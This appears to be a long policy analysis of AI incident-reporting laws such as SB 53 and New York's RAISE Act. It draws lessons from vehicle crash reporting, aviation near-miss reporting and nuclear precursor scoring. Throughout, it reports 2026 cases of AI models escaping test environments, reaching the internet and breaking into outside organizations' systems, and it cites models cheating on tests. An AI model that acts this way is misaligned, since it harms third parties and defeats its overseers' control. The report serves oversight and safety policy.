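Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is reasonable as a general principle, because AI companies suffer phishing attacks and data breaches like other businesses, and the state would learn little about frontier AI from reports of them. But in the Hugging Face intrusion, an AI company's own models carried out the attack. Snow made a similar distinction at the hearing when he said that the summer's incidents differed from ordinary cyber threats because no human had directed the intrusions. A clause limited to intrusions by a developer's own models would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but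 not ordinary phishing attacks or data breaches.

Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that the definition gets the order of events wrong. They think a report should give officials the information they need to judge an incident, but the deception category requires someone to have that information before any report is due. In July, outsiders didn't know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, or whether OpenAI had seen similar behavior before. A state could have used a mandatory report to find out, but instead everyone had to wait for OpenAI to publish the answers voluntarily.

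This objection seems right, and it matters even more for evaluation than for emergency response. If companies report only the incidents they judge to be signs of catastrophic risk, the state's data will depend on those judgments. A cautious company could appear more dangerous than a careless one because it interprets "materially increased" more broadly.

### Other laws and other incidents

New York originally chose a broader definition. According to *From Transparency to Oversight*, the law firm Kilpatrick's analysis of the state's RAISE Act as first passed, a safety incident was an event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The event could involve autonomous behavior, compromised model weights, a failure of safeguards or improper use, and it could qualify even if nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived anyone.

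Legislators then replaced this wording with California's. The later text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same four categories as SB 53, and Arnold and Llerena say that Illinois's SB 315 defines the term identically. New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York also has California's 24-hour rule for imminent dangers.

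New York's rule should produce more consistent data about timing, because a company can't delay the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion. It also closes a gap in California's law by requiring developers to send the state copies of their reports even if New York lets them comply by following federal reporting rules.

But a shorter deadline doesn't help if the event isn't reportable. The next table applies the definitions to six incidents that became public in 2026, as if every law had been in force at the time. KQED describes the Mythos and GitHub cases, and Mission Local and the CalMatters transcript describe the others. The ratings are judgments, since no court has published a decision applying these definitions to the incidents.

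| Incident | SB 53 and the final New York and Illinois laws | RAISE Act as first passed | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher challenged Anthropic's Mythos to escape an isolated system, and it went on to find a route to the wider internet | Probably no | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May | Probably no | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | Uncertain, though California says no | Probably yes | Uncertain |
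| An unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site | Probably no | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations during tests | Probably no | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| A Meta AI system gained unauthorized access to an outside business | Probably no | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. It's unclear how far the code applies to tests of unreleased models, so all of its cells in the table are uncertain.

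None of the six incidents is clearly reportable under the definition that California, New York and Illinois now share. The case for reporting the Hugging Face intrusion is stronger under New York's older wording, because the models acted autonomously, the safeguards failed, and OpenAI called the event a "warning shot". Whether the other five were reportable under that wording depends on whether each was "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

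In Anthropic's cases, an outside vendor had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and the models acted on the mistaken premise that they were still in an exercise. Their instructions were that they had no internet access, and the real organizations had names similar to those of the test's targets. One could read these cases as evidence that capable models will attack real companies or that somebody configured a test badly. It would be strange for the duty to report to depend on which interpretation the company preferred.

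Whether a model entered an outside organization's systems without permission is a factual question and would be much easier to answer. A model did so in the German website, Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta cases. If the law also covered any model that went beyond the limits of its test, it would probably include the GitHub and Mythos cases too.

### What a near-miss clause needs

Reports should be triggered by something that staff can observe at the time. On June 27, OpenAI's responders could see that agents were using an unapproved channel to move through the network, but they couldn't have known whether this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A trigger such as "an AI agent obtains access that its developer did not authorize" would have applied that day, and two companies with the same facts would be more likely to make the same decision about whether to report.

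The clause should also cover every model that a developer runs internally, including models in training. SB 53's incident categories can apply to internal use, but only if a frontier model is involved, meaning one that "was trained" above the computing threshold. A model partway through training may not have reached that threshold yet. The definition also leaves out smaller models. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threats policy at Anthropic, told the August hearing that one of the models in the company's incidents was below the threshold. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with such models.

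A broader trigger would include events of very different importance, so the report should include a severity level. A simple scale might be:

- Level 1: a model exceeds its authorized access but stays within its developer's systems.
- Level 2: a model reaches an outside system without permission but obtains no private data, credentials or control.
- Level 3: a model obtains private data, credentials or control of an outside system.
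- Level 4: a model contributes to an injury or to major damage.

On this scale, the June 27 alert would be level 1 and the Hugging Face intrusion would be level 3. If a state received 20 level 1 reports and no level 3 reports one year, then five of each the next, the total would fall by half even though there were more serious incidents. Severity levels would also let legislators base reporting requirements on how serious an incident is. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping today's narrow categories for the more onerous disclosures and using a wider definition for brief reports.

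Speed and completeness conflict, so they also recommend that laws allow a simple notice when a full report would interfere with the response. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures roughly followed this pattern. It published its first statement on July 21, the day after it made the connection to Hugging Face. On July 28 it updated that statement to add that the models had used accounts on four other services (OpenAI 2026). Its full account on August 26, 36 days after the first statement, revealed that a team had noticed unauthorized activity in late May. An evaluator with only the first statement would have missed this, the most important fact about how well the company's monitoring worked.

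Like California, New York lets developers amend a report but doesn't require them to. A clause could require a notice of a few lines within 72 hours and a full report within, say, 60 days. The full report could cover the questions Arnold and Llerena list, such as how the company detected the problem, how long it took to contain it, and whether similar incidents had happened before. Arnold and Llerena would allow slower reporting of events like the Hugging Face intrusion so that staff can concentrate on containing them. The dates of the early warnings are a reason for a faster first notice, if it's short enough for one person to write in an hour.

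Someone also needs the power to revise the list of reportable events. The governor's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review must consider only who the law covers. It doesn't have to consider what counts as an incident. New York's office must recommend any needed updates to the whole law in its yearly report. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York also gives its regulators direct rulemaking authority, while California relies on recommendations to the Legislature.

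Any list of reportable incidents will need revision because it is likely to reflect the most recent scandal. A clause about intrusions that no human directed would not have covered an espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated in September 2025. According to Guru's testimony, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model against 30 organizations, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Legislators may decide that such misuse belongs in a different reporting system, but they should do so deliberately. Some events may also become so well understood that companies no longer need to report them individually.

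### The costs of asking for more

The most obvious danger is that companies will send more reports than anyone can use. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so a law that made every attempt reportable could make the serious cases hard to find. But the number of reports depends heavily on what triggers one. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases, or one per 47,000 logs, in which models had entered real organizations' systems. Even if other companies had ten times that rate, a small state office could read the reports. Level 1 events would probably be more common, and developers could report them in quarterly batches with a count and a few sentences on each type.

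Reports could also help attackers. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and anyone who obtained a detailed report before the vendor fixed the flaw could have exploited it too. This risk is a strong reason to keep reports confidential and leave technical details out of the first notice, but a weaker reason not to require reports at all, because the state can learn that a model reached an outside system without learning exactly how. OpenAI published a general description within a day of making the connection.

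The incentive not to look for incidents is harder to deal with. Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to search old logs. If every discovery creates legal work and bad publicity, another company might decide not to search. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if a company must report the results of a risk assessment but the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to do less of it. They also point out that under voluntary reporting, the companies that share the most attract the most scrutiny. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence didn't prove they had none. Meta disclosed a containment failure soon afterward.

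Requiring every company to report near misses would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to report them honestly, but by itself it could discourage companies from looking for them. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and by penalizing a failure to report more heavily than the incident itself. They could also ask each company how many hours of agent activity it had monitored. This would help distinguish a company that reported zero incidents after checking 1% of its activity from one that had checked nearly all of it.

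### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for rules forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes this as the first such call by a major AI lab. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

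This wording would be a considerable improvement. The word "could" means a company wouldn't have to wait for harm before reporting, and staff could usually judge within days whether the conduct fit the description. The wording would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably the cases at Anthropic and Meta. It might still miss a model that escaped its test environment but stayed inside its developer's network, as OpenAI's agents had done at the time of some of the early warnings. The monitoring requirement may be the most valuable part for evaluation, because it would make it harder for a company to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

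OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, so some observers doubted its motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who argued that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the expense is probably real.

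The objection is fairly weak while SB 53 covers only companies that can afford to train models above its computing threshold. It would become stronger if legislators lowered that threshold, which Guru suggested they might need to consider. Legislators could compromise by requiring short incident reports from a wider group of developers but continuous monitoring only from the large ones.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. Legislators can take it up in the next one.

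## Crash reporting for automated vehicles and the need for exposure data

Self-driving cars have a much longer record of mandatory incident reporting than frontier AI. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had few sources of timely crash notifications before 2021, and these were inconsistent between companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) then required named companies to report crashes that involved driving automation. The order has the broad, factual trigger that SB 53 lacks, but it doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so the crash reports alone can't show whether the cars are safe.

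### Who reports and what becomes public

The order covers only the companies that NHTSA names. NHTSA initially named 108, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026, the list had 106.

The rules distinguish between two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all of the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has these triggers:

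| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to a hospital, airbag deployment, or a strike of a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

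A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed back control just before impact. The deadline starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Reporting an airbag deployment doesn't require a judgment about whether it demonstrates a higher risk of catastrophe. A company that fails to report faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

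NHTSA publishes the reports every month with the companies' names. Companies may ask to withhold only three fields, all of which an evaluator would particularly want: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its designers intended, and the narrative. NHTSA justifies publishing everything else on the grounds that similar crash information is already widely available from the police. This argument is weaker for AI, because the police do not write reports on incidents such as an agent escaping a test environment.

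### How a new threshold breaks a time series

NHTSA has amended the order three times. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) left the reporting criteria essentially unchanged, and companies began to file through an online portal. The second amendment (NHTSA, 2023) took effect on May 15, 2023. According to Ballard Spahr, it adopted some changes that the industry had wanted and formalized practices that companies already had to follow.

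The third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025, and changed what the totals mean. Companies with automated driving systems previously had to report almost any physical contact. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 such crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. They judged 577 of the crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police, and in 528 of those the automated vehicle did not do the striking. If all 528 had fallen below the new $1,000 damage threshold, the count would have dropped by 72% even if the cars drove no differently. The real drop is probably smaller, because repairing a damaged sensor can easily cost more than $1,000, and any strike of a pedestrian or cyclist is still reportable.

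Researchers can repair this kind of break by applying the new threshold to the old reports. They couldn't do this if the new threshold covered more crashes than the old one, because companies wouldn't have had to report the additional crashes before the change. It is therefore better to start with a broad definition and narrow it later than to start with a narrow one, as SB 53 did.

Smaller changes also affected the data. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, so a missing report can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it forgot to file. The amendment also ended most duplicate reporting of the same crash by different companies. This is an improvement, but it further lowers the raw total. Before the amendment, 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents. According to Waymo, NHTSA removed the zip code field in June 2025 and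 restored it in September, leaving a gap of about three months in that field.

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) objected that the new version dropped some required reports and did little about companies that under-report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) responds that reports of minor "fender benders" rarely lead to useful investigations. The agency kept the 30-second rule, partly because changing it would make trends harder to compare.

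### Why counts could not show safety

When NHTSA first released the data, it warned that it had not adjusted the figures for the number of vehicles or miles driven, which only the manufacturers knew. Waymo's record shows how much that adjustment matters. Teoh and colleagues found that police-reportable crashes of its driverless cars nearly tripled, from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024. But the cars' mileage more than quadrupled, from 9.1 million to 40 million, so the crash rate fell by about a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

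Outsiders can't do this calculation for other companies. The same study found 64 such crashes for Waymo and 41 for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Cruise didn't publish comparable mileage, so we can't tell from these counts which company's cars were safer.

In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined the next month, describing its crash-reporting order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and arguing that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the reporting burden. It can still request mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable for a defect investigator, because a single strange crash can reveal a software fault whatever the mileage. But it means that the public can evaluate only the companies that volunteer their mileage. NHTSA plans to turn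 the order into a permanent regulation, which would give it a chance to reconsider.

Some questions about crashes can be answered without mileage data. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types for automated and human-driven vehicles, using reports from every company that filed them. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones. This comparison helps explain how automated vehicles fail, but it can't establish that they crash less. If a company's total crashes doubled while its single-vehicle crashes stayed the same, its single-vehicle share would halve.

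Jang also found that companies filled in the same field differently. When a car had no driver, Waymo entered "none" as the type of operator, but Cruise entered "remote". A researcher who treated only "none" as driverless would have selected 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

### Combining crash reports with mileage

Teoh and colleagues had to do a lot of work to turn the reports into a fair comparison. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property, events that weren't crashes, and crashes with a human driving. Then they read each remaining narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, they discussed the case. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and government mileage estimates from the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

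This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

In its own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the human rate of 3.77. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo weights it toward the areas where its cars drive most and raises the injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

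Waymo supplies the mileage itself, but it would have to have overstated its miles by a factor of 5.6 (3.77 divided by 0.67) to erase the difference in injury crashes, which seems very unlikely. Selective disclosure is a more serious concern, because a company with a bad record has little reason to volunteer its mileage. The results for Waymo therefore don't establish that driverless cars in general are safe.

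The choice of human benchmark matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. The two analyses cover different years and areas, and only Waymo's adjusts for unreported crashes and for where its cars drive. Even so, Waymo's crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate in its own analysis and about 76% lower in the IIHS one. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person.

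Unreported human crashes could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on how researchers handle them. If Waymo removed its 32% adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The IIHS approach avoids the adjustment but relies on subjective readings of company-written narratives, many of them partly redacted.

Empty cars also make the injury figures harder to interpret. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had no occupants. Jang estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between the share of automated-vehicle crashes that injure someone and the share of human-driven crashes that do. But Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed, an outcome that depends much less on whether the car has passengers. These objections affect how large Waymo's advantage appears more than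 whether it appears to have one.

Even this much driving provides little evidence about deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about six times over 271 million miles, so a comparison could detect only a very large difference. For this reason, Waymo doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately.

### California's disengagement reports

California collected a different indicator, along with mileage. From the mid-2010s, its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often they had "disengaged". A disengagement meant that the software failed and gave up control, or the test driver had to take over for safety.

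The reports were hard to compare because companies had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's test drivers take over 200 times. One reports all 200. The other replays each event in a simulator and reports only the 10 that would have ended in a crash. The first company would look 20 times worse, even though the cars performed identically. Companies also tested in different places, and a mile on a quiet suburban road is much easier than a mile in central San Francisco.

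The indicator also created a bad incentive, because a company could improve its figure by encouraging test drivers to wait longer before taking over. A count of how often engineers interrupt an AI agent would have the same weakness. An evaluator needs both a good count of safety events and the number of miles driven. Disengagement reports included mileage but counted events that were a poor measure of safety, while the federal order collects fairly good crash counts without mileage.

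### What a change in reports can mean

The number of incidents that a regulator receives is the product of four quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × share detected × share reported

The true number of incidents is exposure times the incident rate. The share detected is the fraction of these that the company notices, and the share reported is the fraction of detected incidents that it reports to the regulator.

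Suppose an AI company's agents run for 10 million hours in each of two years, and the company detects every incident. Incidents fall from 20 in the first year to 15 in the second, but the share the company reports rises from 20% to 40%, perhaps because it has hired a better compliance team.

Year 1: 10 million hours × 2 per million × 100% × 20% = 4 reports

Year 2: 10 million hours × 1.5 per million × 100% × 40% = 6 reports

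Reports rise by 50% while true incidents fall by 25%. Knowing the exposure isn't enough to detect the fall, because reports per million hours also rise, from 0.4 to 0.6. The evaluator also needs an estimate of the share of incidents that are reported.

An audit could estimate the share of incidents that the company reports. If outside auditors searched a random sample of the company's logs for year 2 and found ten incidents, four of which the company had reported, they would estimate the share at 40%. Dividing the company's six reports for that year by 0.4 gives 15, the true number of incidents. The estimate would be rough, because with only ten incidents the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 12% to 74%, so the true number could be anywhere from 8 to 49. Auditors would need a large sample, or the same check over several years, to measure a modest change.

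NHTSA notes that manufacturers differ greatly in their ability to receive crash data remotely, and that the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may not learn of a crash unless the owner calls. A manufacturer with better data connections will therefore file more reports than an equally safe competitor. AI companies that monitor more of their agents' activity will have the same disadvantage.

The share of crashes that companies report depends on their honesty and on the legal definition of a reportable crash, so the 2025 threshold change lowered the share for minor crashes. NHTSA checks for missing reports by looking at police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. It took action against Cruise for not fully reporting a crash in which a car dragged a pedestrian. These outside checks would work for some AI incidents, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face, but not for incidents in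 which an agent stays inside its developer's network.

### What exposure could mean for frontier AI

SB 53's four-field incident report doesn't ask about exposure, and AI has no measure as obvious as a mile. The table compares four candidates.

| Measure | Main weakness | Could a statute define it? | Could an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | A faster model does more in an hour | Yes, with rules for idle time and parallel agents | Yes, from activity logs |
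| Internal test runs | A run may last a minute or a week | Only for standardized tests | Partly, since companies can split or combine runs |
| Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes | Companies divide text differently, and most tokens carry little risk | Yes, if each company discloses how it counts | Yes, against billing and computing records |
| Number of deployed systems | One system may have ten users or a hundred million | Yes, but the count would mean little | Yes for hosted products, but hardly for copies of downloadable models |

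Agent-hours are probably the best main measure of exposure for the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, because those incidents happened while models were acting with some independence. A statute could define an agent-hour as one hour in which one running copy of a model works and can use tools without a person approving each action. A hundred copies working for three hours each would make 300 agent-hours. Time spent waiting for a person's reply wouldn't count, so a company couldn't lower its incident rate by leaving idle agents running.

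The weakness of agent-hours is that they don't account for a model's speed. If a new model works twice as fast but is equally likely to misbehave in each task, its incidents per hour will double. Companies could report tokens alongside hours to reveal this, since incidents per billion tokens would stay about the same. Auditors could also use tokens to check reported hours, for example by asking why a company's agent-hours had doubled when its tokens had hardly changed. Tokens would be a poor main measure, because a model that summarizes a long novel uses many tokens but has little opportunity to cause harm.

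The number of test runs is a useful denominator within a single investigation, such as Anthropic's, which found three intrusions in 141,000 logs of test runs. But comparing that rate with another company's would require similar tests. Counting deployed systems, like counting car models on sale, gives very little information about how much they are used.

No single total would be enough, because some hours are much riskier than others. IIHS wanted mileage by month and location for a similar reason, and Teoh and colleagues also wanted companies to separate driverless from supervised miles. In this invented example, a company's agents become safer in both kinds of use:

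| | Year 1 hours | Year 1 incidents per million hours | Year 2 hours | Year 2 incidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | 1 million | 8 | 5 million | 6 |
| Customer use | 9 million | 1 | 5 million | 0.8 |
| All use | 10 million | 1.7 | 10 million | 3.4 |

The overall rate doubles because the company moved many of its agent-hours into internal research, where incidents are more common. A statute should at least require separate figures for internal and customer use, and ideally also for agents with and without internet access. It could also require monthly figures so that evaluators can see what changed when a company released a new model.

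Reporting agent-hours would probably take companies a modest amount of work. NHTSA estimates that its crash reports take about two hours each and 19,208 hours a year in total, or roughly 175 hours per company. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, and many keep logs of what their agents do. The first year would take more work, since companies would have to agree with the state on what counts as working time. Internal agent-hours could reveal how far a company has automated its research, so the state might have to keep each company's figures confidential and publish a rounded total.

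Exposure data wouldn't give AI evaluators the comparison that makes Waymo's results so informative. Police departments record human crashes, and the government estimates how far people drive, so researchers can compare a robotaxi with the drivers it might replace. There is no comparable record of how often human programmers break into other companies' servers per million hours of work, and the human rate is presumably so low that it would be hard to measure. Evaluators would have to compare each AI company with other AI companies or with its own past record.

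## Near-miss reporting in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have studied near misses since the 1970s, because crashes and reactor accidents are too rare for them to learn enough from. In the United States, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential accounts from pilots and other workers to find hazards. The Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program uses reports that nuclear plants must file by law to estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor core. A safety plan law could borrow from both, but only the nuclear program produces a number that an evaluator can track over time. Producing that number requires engineering knowledge that nobody yet has about frontier AI.

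### From a pilot's report to an alert

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. The crew told United but had no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could fine them or suspend their licenses. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a paper on the system's design, the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no enforcement power over pilots, to act as a third party. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

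NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data through 2023, describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker files it online or by post. A strip at the top of the form carries the person's name and address.
2. Within five working days, two analysts with long experience in aviation read it and decide how urgently it needs attention.
3. If it describes a hazard, staff remove the identifying details and send an alert to an organization that can fix the problem.
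4. Staff combine reports about the same event and pick some for fuller analysis. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify the account.
5. Staff return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and delete the identifying data.
6. After a final check, the coded record goes into a public database, and staff destroy the original.

Reporters also get limited protection from penalties. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. An older FAA circular, *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, says that NASA refers ASRS reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names left in.

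Many of the resulting alerts are about mundane problems. In 2023, ASRS staff told Los Angeles International Airport about confusing taxiway markings, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert that year led the FAA to correct two charts that showed different directions for waiting aircraft to circle. ASRS can't order anyone to make such changes. Researchers also use the reports to study wider problems such as fatigue, and since 2007 ASRS has worked with the FAA on a study of aircraft that hit another plane's turbulent wake.

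By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. It clearly helped to fix particular hazards, but nobody can tell from these totals how many accidents it prevented.

### Why ASRS counts are not rates

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times more dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but this doesn't mean that the remaining flights were safer. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article on the system, warns that people often treat ASRS data as statistically valid when they are not.

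Reporting is voluntary, so a change in the number of reports may reflect any of the factors in the previous section, including how much people fly and how willing they are to report. The penalty waiver also affects their willingness. If an airline starts to monitor flight data automatically, a pilot who flew too low may expect to be caught and file a report to qualify for the waiver. Reports would rise because of the monitoring, even if pilots flew exactly as before. The public database is also distorted because it contains only the reports that analysts chose for fuller analysis.

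An AI reporting system built like ASRS would have the same limits. It might be very good at revealing flaws in a popular type of test environment, but legislators couldn't use its yearly number of reports to judge whether a safety plan law had reduced risk.

### Scoring an event by what could have happened next

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its program for a purpose much closer to evaluation. A review committee had recommended in 1978 that the agency analyze potentially serious events as they appeared. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 strengthened the case, and the NRC started the program that summer. The program's aim has always been to measure risk across all US plants rather than grade individual ones, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

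Nuclear plants must report certain failures and shutdowns to the NRC. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that few of these reports turn out to matter. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and reviewers screened out 141 with a checklist. Analysts examined the other 24 and classified nine as accident precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection of a problem for which the plant had not filed such a report.

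The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines the score, a probability of core damage, differently for two kinds of event. If something such as a loss of outside power upset the plant, the score is the probability that core damage would follow, given the equipment that failed and the safeguards that remained. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage while it was broken.

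An event is a precursor if it scores at least 10^-6 (one in a million), "important" at 10^-4, and "significant" at 10^-3 (one in a thousand). To keep routine shutdowns out of the count, some plants have a higher precursor threshold for upsets. If a standard loss of cooling equipment would score above 10^-6 at a plant, that score becomes the plant's threshold. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in 2024 scored 6 × 10^-6 but didn't count as a precursor, because the threshold there was 1.8 × 10^-5.

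To see how the scoring works, suppose that a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two backup diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing. If both fail, operators have a 90% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The calculation follows an event tree, a diagram that branches according to whether each safeguard works. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

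Both generators available: 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004, or 4 × 10^-5

One generator already out for repair: 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 2 × 10^-3

The same storm scores 50 times higher if one generator is out for repair, even if the lights never go out. Now suppose that there is no storm, but one generator is broken for three months, during which the chance of losing outside power is 1%. The score is that chance multiplied by the difference between the two results above:

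0.01 × (0.002 − 0.00004) ≈ 0.00002, or 2 × 10^-5

Nobody outside the plant would have noticed anything, but the broken generator is still a precursor.

A similar event happened at the Catawba 2 reactor in 1996, when a transformer failed during a storm while one generator was out for maintenance. The other generator started, but a faulty breaker kept it from supplying power for almost two and a half hours. The NRC scored the event at 2 × 10^-3.

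The NRC can do these calculations because it has a computer model of each plant that represents how equipment can fail and what backups can take over. Engineers have worked out the main sequences of failures that lead to core damage. They also have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, partly because plants test them regularly.

### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

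In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the coolant. The leak had probably lasted for six to eight years. Later that year, the plant also found that debris could have clogged the sump, a basin from which emergency pumps would recirculate water after a leak, and that debris in the water could have made the high-pressure pumps fail.

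The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated the combined risk over the year before the discovery. Most of it came from one sequence, in which the lid breaks open, the sump clogs and operators can't recover:

0.03 (large leak) × 0.2 (sump fails) × 0.8 (no recovery) = 0.0048

Including the other sequences, the total was 6 × 10^-3, or about six chances in a thousand. The event is the most recent on the program's list of significant precursors.

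The analysis also shows why faults should be scored together. Alone, the damaged lid scored above 10^-4, while best estimates for the sump and the pumps were a few in a million each. The lid made a large leak far more likely, and the sump made such a leak much harder to survive. OpenAI's early warnings in 2026 raise a similar problem, because one team didn't know what another had noticed. A reporting form that treats each failure as a separate event can miss a dangerous combination.

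The score is for core damage, not for a release of radiation. The NRC pointed out that the reactor vessel was only one of three barriers against a release, and that the other two were intact.

### What the scores can tell Congress

The NRC includes significant precursors in its yearly reports to Congress and has used "zero significant precursors a year" as a performance target. Congress therefore gets an indicator that can get worse before anyone is harmed. The latest report, *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), covers events important to public health or safety. The NRC found none at a commercial nuclear plant that year.

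This table gives the number of significant precursors in the NRC's 2024 program description and the sum of their scores. It excludes Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1979 | 33 | 0.96 |
| 1980s | 12 | 0.044 |
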